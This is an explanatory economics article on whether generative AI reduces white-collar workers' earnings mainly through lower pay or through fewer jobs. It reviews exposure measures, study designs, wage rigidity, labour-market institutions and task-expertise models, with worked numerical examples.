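# Does AI Harm White-Collar Workers Mainly Through Lower Pay or Through Lost Jobs?

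## Pay, hours and jobs: the ways AI can reduce what workers earn

White-collar workers work mainly with information: they include managers, professionals such as accountants, lawyers and software developers, and clerical, sales and customer-service staff. Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code and images, can now do part of their work. An employer who needs less of their labour can lower pay, cut hours or employ fewer people. Economists have published a large body of research on workers' incomes since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they disagree about which of these is happening. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found lower pay in the affected US occupations and no detectable change in employment, while *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found reduced hiring of young workers and little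 movement in salaries.

The answer matters partly because the unemployment rate, the statistic that gets the most attention, captures only some of the possible damage. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and 2.4% among people with at least a bachelor's degree (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). Average hourly earnings had risen 3.0% over the year, but prices had risen 3.7% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier.

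The unemployment rate fell over the year even though slightly fewer people had jobs, because the labour force shrank by about a million. Broadly, the bureau counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, could take one and have looked in the past four weeks. A jobless graduate who stops searching is no longer counted as unemployed. A graduate who trained as an analyst but works in a café counts as employed, and so do the 4.5 million people who were working part time in November but wanted full-time work. These national figures don't isolate the effect of AI, but they show how earnings can weaken while the unemployment rate looks reassuring.

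### The wage bill and its margins

Total pay in an occupation or firm is its wage bill, which has three components:

wage bill = hourly pay × hours per worker × number of workers

In an occupation of 1,000 people who each earn $80,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, the annual wage bill is $80 million. Employers can reduce it by $4 million by cutting any one of hourly pay, hours or jobs by 5%. If they cut hourly pay, each worker loses $4,000 a year. If they cut hours, each worker loses the same amount but gains 100 hours of free time. If they cut jobs, 50 people each lose $80,000 a year for as long as they have no other work, and the other 950 lose nothing.

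Small percentage changes in hourly pay, hours and headcount roughly add up. If pay falls 2%, hours fall 1% and headcount falls 2%, the wage bill shrinks by about 5%. The changes can also offset one another. If 50 of 1,000 workers lose their jobs and the other 950 get a 5% raise, the wage bill falls by only 0.25%, even though the 50 have lost their wages. Salaried staff who work longer for the same salary take a cut in hourly pay, but the wage bill does not change.

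Economists call any quantity that changes in response to demand for labour a "margin of adjustment". For AI, it helps to separate five: the pay of current staff, the pay of new hires, hours, hiring and layoffs. Separating current staff from new hires matters because employers can usually lower starting pay or hire fewer people before they cut the pay, hours or jobs of current staff.

Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 people leave in an ordinary year and that employers normally replace all of them. If employers replace only 70, the occupation shrinks to 950 without any layoffs. The loss falls on the 50 people who would have been hired, who never appear in the occupation's records. They lose the difference between the salary they would have had and whatever they earn instead. If employers fill all 120 places but offer 10% less, average pay in the occupation falls by only 1.2% in the first year,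 because the other 880 people are still on their old salaries. A study of average pay could therefore miss the cut for some time, which is why Azar and colleagues expected advertised pay and starting pay to respond sooner than the pay of all workers.

### How researchers decide which jobs are exposed

No one has a full record of which workers use AI and for what. Most studies therefore rank occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or already does. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O\*NET, a US database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality.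 A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. For example, an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two score 1, four score 0.5 and four score 0, has a score of (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.4.

On this scale, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. A high score can mean that AI does a task in place of the worker or that it helps the worker finish sooner. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between the two.

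Other scores draw on records of what people ask AI systems to do. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes such records as the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined the index with the earlier ratings into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. The measure gives full weight to use in which people hand the whole task to the model, and half weight to use in which they work with the model. The economists then weighted the tasks by the time workers spend on each.

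The two approaches give very different levels of exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of the work, but observed exposure was 33%. Raters marked authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, but the task had not appeared in Claude's records. Laws, software requirements and the need for a human check can all limit uses that are technically possible.

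White-collar jobs dominate the top of both rankings, but their exposure varies. Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rises with pay and with the preparation a job requires. No workers in occupations that take about three months to learn had more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% and 26.5% of workers in the two groups that need the most preparation. Jobs that rely on programming and writing tended to score high, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tended to score low. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, with customer service representatives at 70% and data entry workers at 67%. Those three jobs pay very different salaries, so high exposure doesn't always mean high pay, even though the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers and sales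 managers among the office jobs with fairly low scores.

### What the scores miss

Task ratings depend heavily on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico gave three leading AI models the same tasks and instructions in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models. When the researchers used the three sets of scores in the same employment analysis, the estimated effects for individual workers varied 2.4-fold. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) repeated the exercise for Britain with nine models, and the share of jobs rated highly exposed ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The models agreed much better on the order of occupations than on the level of exposure, which is somewhat reassuring for studies that only compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but not for headlines about what percentage of jobs AI will affect.

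Usage records have a different flaw because Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, divided each occupational group's share of conversations by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical workers account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 3.4% of US jobs, a ratio of more than nine. For food preparation workers, the ratio is below one tenth. A score built from these conversations therefore mixes how useful AI is in a job with how many people in that job use Claude. Yin and Ogut then ran the same employment analysis ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimate varied by a factor of 1.9, and Claude's consumer and business records gave results of opposite sign. When they reweighted Anthropic's data to match the actual workforce, the estimated employment effect shrank by 93%.

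Usage data are better at capturing workers whom AI assists than workers whom it replaces, because if a firm automates a task and the worker leaves, that worker's conversations with AI disappear from the records. The data may also understate what AI can do for the workers who remain. In a user survey that Anthropic (2026) launched in April 2026 to complement its index, respondents reported that AI could do a higher share of their work than their occupation's observed exposure implied.

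Scores also go out of date. The 2023 ratings describe what language models could do early that year, before AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were in common use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) tested whether three established measures, including the Eloundou ratings and the Anthropic index, could predict which firms changed their job advertising after Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code 2.0. They mostly could not, but measures designed around agents could.

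AI exposure scores bear some relation to how people later used AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of the tasks they observed in Claude's records were ones the 2023 raters had judged feasible. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* is therefore a little too severe in concluding that the scores are conjecture and not measurement. But a study that relies on a single score deserves less trust than one whose result holds when other scores are used.

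### Comparing exposed workers with everyone else

With a score in hand, researchers need a way to separate AI from everything else that moves pay and jobs. Their standard tool is difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in two groups before and after an event:

estimated effect = change in more exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

The event is nearly always the release of ChatGPT. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing it: the release was public, its date is exact, and an exposure index from before the release cannot have been fitted to what happened afterwards. But workplaces adopted the technology gradually, so any effect should build over the years.

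The method assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can check whether the groups did so before 2022, but not whether they would have continued to. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. For instance, they are easier to do from home, and some employers overhired for them during the pandemic. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reviewed the evidence on AI and jobs and judged it inconclusive, partly because such differences could also explain the gaps.

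Even when the assumption holds, the result only shows how pay in exposed occupations changed relative to pay in others. Suppose average pay rises 10% in exposed occupations, from $80,000 to $88,000, and 15% in the others, from $50,000 to $57,500. The estimate is minus 5 percentage points, and a paper may well describe it as a decline in wages, although the exposed workers got an $8,000 raise. Adjusting for inflation does not change the gap much, because the same adjustment applies to both groups. Whether exposed workers can afford less than before depends on their own real wages.

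Employment figures also need careful reading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and rose by about 10% in the less exposed group. If both groups started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap comes from jobs lost in the exposed group, and the rest comes from growth in the less exposed group.

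These designs also cannot measure the total effect of AI, because anything AI does to both groups equally cancels out. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that if unemployment had risen in parallel for all workers, they would not have attributed the rise to AI. AI may also affect the comparison group in different ways. Two economists at the investment firm Apollo, whose work Axios reported in *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in highly exposed occupations. Part of that gap may come from electricians and construction workers, whose pay has risen because AI companies need data centres. Their raises widen the gap without reducing office workers' cash pay. But if office workers who cannot find jobs move into less exposed occupations and push down pay there, the measured gap narrows while the total harm grows.

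### When average pay rises and nobody gets a raise

Average pay depends on both who is working and how much each person earns. When average pay changes because the mix of people in work has changed, economists call it a composition effect. Hiring fewer junior staff produces a large composition effect.

A hypothetical firm pays 80 experienced employees $100,000 each and 20 juniors $50,000 each, an average of $90,000. Ten juniors leave for other jobs and the firm, which now uses AI for much of their work, does not replace them. Average pay among the remaining 90 people is $94,444, almost 5% higher, though no one has had a raise and the wage bill has fallen from $9 million to $8.5 million. If the firm then cut every salary by 3%, average pay would still be $91,611, above where it started. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that AI had made these workers better paid. If experienced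 people left instead, the average would fall even without a pay cut.

Researchers address this in two main ways. One is to adjust for the make-up of the workforce, as Azar and colleagues did when they checked whether changes in education, experience, gender and race could account for lower starting pay. The other is to follow the same people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at job-stayers, workers employed continuously by one firm, and at new hires. Their payroll data cover only base pay, not the bonuses, commissions and shares that make up much of the income in some of the most exposed jobs. A cut to bonuses alone would therefore not show up in the data.

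## What decides whether pay or employment falls

Economists who agree that AI will reduce demand for white-collar work can still disagree about what happens to pay. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar reports that he and four other economists all expected AI to reduce demand for white-collar jobs, but he treats its effects on employment, hours and wages as separate questions. How much a fall in demand lowers pay rather than employment depends partly on what else the workers could do and partly on whether employers can and will cut pay.

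### Supply and demand

Suppose AI changes the amount of labour that employers in an occupation want at current pay by d percent, where a minus sign means a fall. If pay then drops, employers want some of that labour back. The elasticity of demand, a, is the percentage by which the labour they want rises when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, b, is the percentage by which the labour on offer shrinks when pay falls by 1%, because some people leave the occupation or never enter it. In logarithms, which for small changes are nearly the same as percentages:

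change in labour wanted = d − a × change in pay

change in labour offered = b × change in pay

Pay settles where the two are equal, which gives:

change in pay = d / (a + b)

change in employment = b × d / (a + b)

The table applies this to a 10% fall in demand, with a equal to 1.

| Case | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Workers have few alternatives (b = 0.5) | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| Workers can move easily (b = 3) | −2.5% | −7.5% |
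| Pay cannot fall | 0% | −10% |

The wage bill shrinks by about 10% in every row, but different people bear the loss. When pay can move, employment falls by b percent for each 1% fall in pay, so b alone determines how the loss is split between pay and employment. The demand elasticity, a, determines the size of both changes. If a were 2 instead of 1, the first row would show pay down 4% and employment down 2%, still a ratio of two to one. The workers who leave in the first two rows have something better to do than work for less, while those who lose their jobs in the last row want to work at the going rate but can't find anyone to hire them.

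For a single occupation, b mostly reflects how easily workers can move to other occupations. A tax specialist with 20 years in one niche will probably accept a large pay cut before leaving, while a customer service representative who could do several other office jobs for similar money will leave after a small one. Over time b rises, because students can choose other courses and older workers retire. The same fall in demand may therefore reduce pay at first and employment later. AI also affects many office occupations at once, which makes the alternatives worse and gives people less reason to leave. More of the loss then falls on pay than a study of one occupation would suggest. Brookings points out that research on AI has focused relatively little on labour supply, which determines how the loss divides between pay and employment.

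AI can also change the supply of workers directly. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that pay can fall when AI takes over the expert part of a job, because more people then qualify for the rest.

### How AI changes the demand for labour

Economists disagree about the size and sign of d. Most analyse them with a model that Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo developed for earlier kinds of automation. In the model, production requires a range of tasks, and firms give each one to people or machines, whichever costs less. When machines become able to do more tasks, people lose that work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, so firms can sell more and customers have money left to spend elsewhere. Both raise demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, which is called the productivity effect. Technology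 can also create tasks in which people have the advantage, and these bring labour back into production.

In the simplest version of the model, every task accounts for an equal share of spending, so the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do:

wage bill = value of output × fraction of tasks done by people

If AI reduces the share of output paid to workers from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by 11% to keep the wage bill the same. If output grows by only 3%, the wage bill falls by about 7%. If new tasks raise the share back up to 57%, the same 3% growth leaves the wage bill down by about 2%.

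The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. Suppose a firm pays workers $100 to process a claim. Software that does it for $95 displaces them as completely as software that does it for $5, but it leaves the firm only $5 per claim, instead of $95, to lower prices or expand. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology that displaces workers but saves little "so-so". For a given number of displaced workers, a so-so AI system is therefore worse for labour demand than an excellent one, although an excellent one is likely to displace more people.

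Whether lower costs bring in enough extra business depends on the elasticity of product demand, e: the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Let g be the percentage reduction in the labour needed for each unit of output, and s the share of labour in total costs. If firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by s × g and, at unchanged pay:

change in labour demand = (e × s − 1) × g

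For example, AI might reduce the labour needed for a tax return by 10%. If labour makes up 60% of the cost, the price then falls by 6%. People need only so many tax returns, so e might be 0.5, in which case sales rise by 3% and demand for accountants' labour falls by 7%. Custom software might have an e of 2, because many small firms want it but cannot afford it. The same 6% price cut would then raise sales by 12% and labour demand by 2%. If the firm keeps the saving as profit instead of cutting the price, sales do not rise and its demand for labour falls by the full 10%.

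The extra demand may also arise in a different occupation. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, made this point about software in a CNBC story, which 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026) summarised in Chinese. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies can spend the savings in other departments and raise demand for other staff. That helps workers as a whole but not necessarily software developers.

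New tasks are the hardest part to predict, because exposure scores cover only work that already exists. Brookings reviews research on earlier technologies, which found that new occupations add to employment, particularly when inventions help people do their work instead of automating it. However, workers who lose their jobs may not get the new ones.

National figures are consistent with more than one reading of this model. The economics blog Noahpinion cites Acemoglu and Restrepo to argue that automation can create jobs as easily as it destroys them, and notes that the share of prime-age Americans with jobs is close to its record high. But in the second quarter of 2026, the labour share in the US nonfarm business sector fell to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Displacement would lower the labour share even if employment stayed high.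 The share has been falling for decades, though, and some researchers blame automation that predates generative AI.

### Why employers seldom cut pay

The formula for pay assumes that pay can fall, but employers rarely cut it in money terms. Economists call this wage rigidity. Payroll records give the clearest evidence, since people often misreport their pay or hours in surveys. In *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2021) used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering about 20 million workers a month between 2008 and 2016. Among workers who stayed in their jobs, only 2% took a cut in base pay in a given year, and about 35% had no change. Even during the recession that began in 2007, only 6.6% of salaried workers who stayed in their jobs took a cut.

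Bonuses vary much more than base pay. When Grigsby and colleagues included them, 16% of workers who stayed in their jobs earned less than the year before. Bonuses made up about 3% of earnings for workers in the middle of the base-pay distribution and about 10% for those at the 95th percentile, so they matter more in senior white-collar jobs. But their size and frequency hardly followed the business cycle, which suggests that employers did not use them much to lower pay when demand fell.

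Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found little movement in salaries, also used ADP records. Those records show few pay cuts even in a deep recession, so flat base pay among job-stayers is weak evidence that demand for their work has held up.

Workers are more willing to take pay cuts than employers are to propose them. Davis and Krolikowski (2025), in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*, surveyed people who had recently started to receive unemployment benefits in Illinois. They asked those who did not expect to be recalled whether they would have taken a randomly chosen pay cut of between 5% and 25% to keep their job for another 12 months. Sixty percent would have accepted a 5% cut, and a third would have accepted a 25% cut. Yet fewer than 3% of all respondents had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer to avoid losing the job, and only 7 of 2,567 had raised the idea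 themselves.

Nearly four in ten respondents did not know why their employer had never suggested a pay cut. Another 16% thought a cut would have hurt morale or driven the best workers to quit, concerns that employers cite more often in surveys. A pay cut angers the workers who stay, and those who can most easily find another job may leave first, whereas a layoff lets the employer choose who leaves.

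Davis and Krolikowski estimate that in about a quarter of the layoffs, both sides would have preferred some lower wage to the layoff. In the rest, no pay cut the worker would accept could have made the job worth keeping. Layoffs of this second kind could be a large share where AI replaces workers outright. If software does a job for a tenth of the salary, an offer to work for 25% less would not save it. Only 9% of the people invited answered the survey, and it could not include workers who had kept their jobs by agreeing to a cut. But if negotiations over pay cuts were common, some would have failed, and the people who lost their jobs anyway would have appeared in the sample.

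Rigid pay may not be the cause of the layoffs. Zaloilo (2025), in *Endogenous Wage Rigidity and Layoffs*, built a model in which firms respond to bad times by dismissing the workers who fit their jobs least well, while keeping pay steady for the others. Recently hired workers face the highest risk of layoff in this model. Pay in the model looks rigid because of how firms choose whom to dismiss, so making it more flexible would not necessarily save jobs. The surveys of workers and employers support the older view that morale and contracts make pay hard to cut, but they cannot show how many jobs more flexible pay would have saved.

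### Inflation, new hires and freelancers

Inflation allows real wages to fall without salary cuts. In the first row of the table, pay has to fall by 6.7%. If prices rise by 3.7% a year, freezing salaries for just under two years achieves this. At 2% inflation, it takes about three and a half years. The freeze also reduces job losses. After one year at 3.7% inflation, frozen pay has lost 3.6% of its value, so if a = 1, employment has to fall by only 6.4%, rather than the 10% needed if real pay had stayed the same. These figures assume that the employer's own prices rise with inflation.

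Employers can cut real pay without a complete freeze. A 2% raise when prices rise by 3.7% is a real cut of 1.6%, and it probably causes less resentment than an announced pay cut of 1.6%. Most of the evidence on rigid pay comes from years when inflation was about 2% or lower, so rigidity may protect real wages less in 2026 than it did then.

A fall in demand should lower pay for new hires sooner than for existing staff. New hires have no current salary to cut, and a low starting offer damages morale less than a pay cut. Freelancers are even more exposed because they agree a price for each job or contract, so a client can offer less next time without changing a pay scale or waiting for an annual review.

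For new employees, however, evidence from past downturns is less clear than the theory. In *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, Hazell and Taska (2025) tracked the pay in successive US online advertisements for the same job title at the same workplace from 2010 to 2020. Posted wages typically changed only once every five or six quarters and were four times as likely to rise as to fall. They rose when state unemployment fell but did not fall when it rose. Grigsby and colleagues likewise concluded that new hires' pay was about as flexible as that of existing workers. One likely reason is that paying a newcomer much less than existing colleagues would seem unfair.

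If posted wages do not fall, employers adjust by hiring less. In an earlier draft, Hazell and Taska (2020) put their measured wage rigidity into a standard model of job search, and unemployment responded almost four times as strongly to a fall in labour demand as to a rise. This suggests that AI would harm young workers mainly through lost openings rather than lower starting pay.

This evidence has limits. The main sample in Hazell and Taska covers only 0.8% of US vacancies, since few advertisements give an exact wage and enough detail to match them over time. Tracking wages by job title also misses one way firms can cut costs. A firm that used to advertise for a senior analyst at $95,000 can advertise for an analyst at $75,000 and use AI to make up some of the difference in experience. Neither job's posted wage has fallen, but the new hire earns $20,000 less than the previous one. In the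 ADP records, 38% of workers who changed employers moved to a lower base salary. Employers who believe that AI has permanently reduced the value of a job also have more reason to revise its pay than employers who are waiting for a recession to end.

### Safety nets and collective agreements

Institutions affect both what workers will accept and what employers may offer. Unemployment benefits let people hold out for a job close to their old salary, so pay falls less but more people are out of work for a time. People take worse-paid work sooner where benefits are low or run out quickly. Strict dismissal rules make layoffs expensive and push employers towards freezing recruitment. Subsidies for short-time work, such as Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, lead employers to make some of the adjustment by cutting hours. Collective agreements set minimum pay levels. In the Illinois survey, 45% of those who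 had lost union jobs said their contract had ruled out a pay cut. The Economic Policy Institute argues that the balance of power between workers and employers, more than AI itself, will decide how workers fare.

In September 2026 Acemoglu applied this reasoning to the United States. According to 凤凰网, citing CNBC, he said the harm from AI may eventually appear more in lower wages than in lower employment, because Americans change jobs easily and have a fairly weak safety net. He also said there was no convincing evidence yet of a significant effect on wages in any industry or group, although he saw growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs.

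The effect of easy movement between jobs depends on whether employment is measured in one occupation or across the whole economy. In the supply-and-demand formula, workers who can easily leave an occupation have a high b, so employment in that occupation takes most of the loss. For the economy as a whole, b is low because most people need to work and a weak safety net gives them little choice, so pay takes most of the loss. If an occupation of 1,000 people who each earn $80,000 sheds 100 of them, and all 100 soon find other jobs at $68,000, a study of the occupation will show a 10% fall in employment and no change in pay. National statistics will show no lost jobs and $1.2 million less in wages each year. Acemoglu's forecast concerns the whole economy, so a fall in employment in exposed occupations would not refute it.

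US unemployment figures are consistent with his view so far. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. Workers who leave exposed occupations may be finding other jobs quickly, perhaps at lower pay, or AI may not have displaced many workers yet. The comparison leaves out graduates who have never held a job, because they have no previous occupation.

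If institutions matter as much as Acemoglu suggests, the same fall in demand should eliminate more jobs but reduce pay less in European countries where collective agreements cover most workers. In 1994 Paul Krugman made a similar argument about falling demand for less-skilled workers, which he thought had produced low pay in the United States and high unemployment in Europe. David Card, Francis Kramarz and Thomas Lemieux tested this argument in *Changes in the Relative Structure of Wages and Employment* (1999) by comparing the United States, Canada and France in the 1980s. The relative pay of less-skilled workers fell in the United States and held steady in France, as the argument predicts, but they found little evidence that the relative employment of these workers fell more in France. French institutions seem to have protected pay without the expected job losses, at least over that decade.

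Portugal fits the theory less well, even though sector-wide agreements are common there. Hazell and Taska cite a 2012 study by Martins, Solon and Thomas, which tracked the real wages that Portuguese firms paid to people entering the same jobs year after year. Pay for new hires and for existing staff was about equally rigid, as in the United States, but both followed the business cycle more closely than American pay did. Inflation may partly explain this. The Portuguese records go back to the early 1980s, when prices were rising by more than 20% a year, and an agreement to raise salaries by 15% in such a year would still cut real pay. Collective bargaining may therefore protect European pay from AI less than the simple contrast with the United States implies, particularly if inflation stays high.

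## How the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over

The supply-and-demand formula treats AI as a change in how much labour employers want. But AI can also change how many people are able to do a job, which can move pay and employment in opposite directions. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) sets out a theory of when this happens and tests it on four decades of computerisation in the United States.

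### Expert and inexpert tasks

Most jobs bundle tasks that need different amounts of expertise, meaning scarce knowledge or skill that the labour market rewards. A tax accountant decides whether a client can claim a deduction, but also types in figures and files receipts. Autor and Thompson rank tasks and workers on a single scale of expertise. They assume that workers can do any task up to their own level and none above it, and that whoever holds a job must do every task in it that machines don't. The hardest of those tasks therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

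Autor and Thompson add a third effect of automation to the displacement and productivity effects: once a machine takes over a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. How this affects pay depends on which task the machine takes over.

Suppose software takes over accountants' typing and filing. Accountants still need to know tax law, and they now spend most of the day applying it. Their pay rises because each of them produces more and few other people can do the remaining work. Staff who were good at paperwork but weak on tax law no longer qualify, so employment falls. In the formal model, however, employment in such an occupation stays level and falls only relative to jobs that have become easy to enter.

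Now suppose software takes over the decisions about deductions and leaves people to type, file and greet clients. Many more people can do those tasks, and they move into the occupation from worse-paid jobs, so its employment rises and its pay falls. This helps the newcomers but hurts the accountants who spent years learning tax law.

One occupation can go through both stages. In the model, experts' pay rises as machines gradually take over the easier tasks, then drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work when machines take over the hardest one. Pay in an occupation could therefore fall later even if AI is raising it now.

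### What happened when computers took over tasks

Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in a task by scoring the words in its official description. Words score higher if they are rare in ordinary writing and used mostly in one field, as specialists' terms tend to be. "Elasticity" scores high because it is rare and used mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is also rare but scores lower because it appears in many fields. The researchers averaged the word scores for each task, then the task scores for each occupation. They compared government task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for instance, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computers.

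The measure works badly for managers. Official descriptions of their work use plain phrases such as "improve efficiency", which score as inexpert. Among managers and executives, higher scores went with lower pay. Across all occupations, though, the scores predicted pay well, even after the researchers controlled for education.

Changes in expertise moved pay and employment in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5.1%. Together these estimates imply that the total wages paid in the occupation fell by about 3.3%. A fall in expertise had the reverse effects.

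The number of tasks also mattered, but it moved pay and employment in the same direction. An occupation with 10% more tasks had about 3.3% higher pay and 14% more employment. Losing tasks therefore works like the fall in demand described in the previous section, while a change in expertise works like a change in the supply of workers. Automation usually removes tasks and changes the expertise a job requires, so it has both effects.

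These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also looked for evidence of cause. Computers mainly took over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Such tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 but two thirds of those that later disappeared. The researchers calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Relative pay fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

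The employment results are weaker. The researchers found a relation between the predicted change in expertise and employment only after they dropped four occupations with exceptionally large job losses, including telephone operators and office machine operators. They also had to leave out typists and bank tellers, because all of those workers' tasks counted as routine, which left none to score. The theory assumes that people keep some tasks in every occupation, so it does not cover jobs that machines take over almost entirely, which is the worst case for white-collar workers worried about AI.

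Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation for falling employment in occupations that became more expert. Customers may not have wanted much more of what these workers produced, so fewer workers were needed. The researchers also could not say precisely how much of the change in pay was a composition effect, caused by less expert people entering an occupation at lower salaries.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

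Two clerical jobs illustrate the theory. In 1980 inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks, and both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. The table gives Autor and Thompson's estimates, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
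| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over basic arithmetic and filing, leaving clerks with the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and price calculations that had required training, so workers were left to count and stock.

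Online retail also increased the demand for warehouse labour, which probably explains part of the growth in the number of inventory clerks. But higher demand alone would have raised their pay. Since pay fell while employment nearly tripled, the number of people able and willing to do the work must have grown faster than demand. For accounting clerks, a fall in demand could explain the lost jobs but not the higher pay.

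Average real pay in the United States rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so accounting clerks' pay rose by about 11% relative to the average worker's, while inventory clerks' pay fell by about 31%. If hours per worker did not change, total wages fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. A study would have had to measure both pay and employment to find the harm to both groups, because pay fell for inventory clerks and employment fell for accounting clerks.

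### Why an exposure score cannot predict both

The supply-and-demand formula needs only one more term to include this effect. Let q be the percentage change in the labour on offer at current pay that results from AI changing who can do the job. With d, a and b as before:

change in pay = (d − q) / (a + b)

change in employment = (b × d + a × q) / (a + b)

The next table again assumes that AI reduces demand by 10%, with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

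| Effect on who can do the job | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| No change (q = 0) | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| More people qualify (q = 5%) | −10% | 0% |
| Fewer people qualify (q = −10%) | 0% | −10% |

The wage bill again shrinks by about 10%, but the whole loss comes from lower pay in the second row and from lost jobs in the third. The second row resembles what Azar and colleagues found in exposed US occupations, and the third what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. This does not reconcile the two studies, because they cover many of the same occupations, but it does mean that salaries can stay flat while employment falls even if employers are willing to cut pay.

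All three rows could have the same exposure score, because the score measures how much of the work AI can do but not how hard the rest is. To try to measure that difficulty, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, had language models rate the expertise that each task in 923 occupations requires, with and without AI. They then estimated how many more workers would qualify for each occupation with AI. The estimates varied widely even among occupations with nearly identical exposure.

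Their ratings also cover cases where AI makes a task easier without taking it over, which Autor and Thompson's model leaves out. A nurse practitioner with a good AI assistant might do parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician. Hosseini and Lichtinger expect such changes to bring in the most competitors for work somewhat below the top of the expertise scale. At the very top, so few people are close to qualifying that even a large drop in the expertise required lets few in.

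### Tests on AI

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026), Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas applied similar reasoning to pay since ChatGPT's release. He assumes that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge that comes with experience. Work that needs only textbook knowledge is the expert part of a new graduate's job but the inexpert part of an experienced colleague's. AI should then reduce pay in occupations where experience matters little and raise it where experience matters a lot.

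Davis studied 205 US occupations for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates both entry-level and experienced pay. The percentage gap between the two, which he called the experience premium, was under 10% for ticket agents and fast-food cooks, 40% in the median occupation and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. He related wage growth since late 2022 to an established index of AI exposure.

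Overall he found no relation between exposure and wage growth, but when he allowed the relation to vary with the experience premium, it did. In occupations with no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. At the median premium it was a negligible 0.05 points lower, and at the 90th percentile it was 0.2 points higher. These figures imply that the relation changes sign at a premium of about 50%, and more than half of the occupations have a premium below that.

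The effects are small. If the 0.28 points are an annual rate, a worker on $50,000 in the more exposed occupation would earn about $420 less after three years. A premium of zero is at the edge of the data, among jobs such as fast-food cooking that have little to do with office work. The bureau's pay figures come from a statistical model, so they are less reliable than payroll records, especially for the gap between new and experienced workers.

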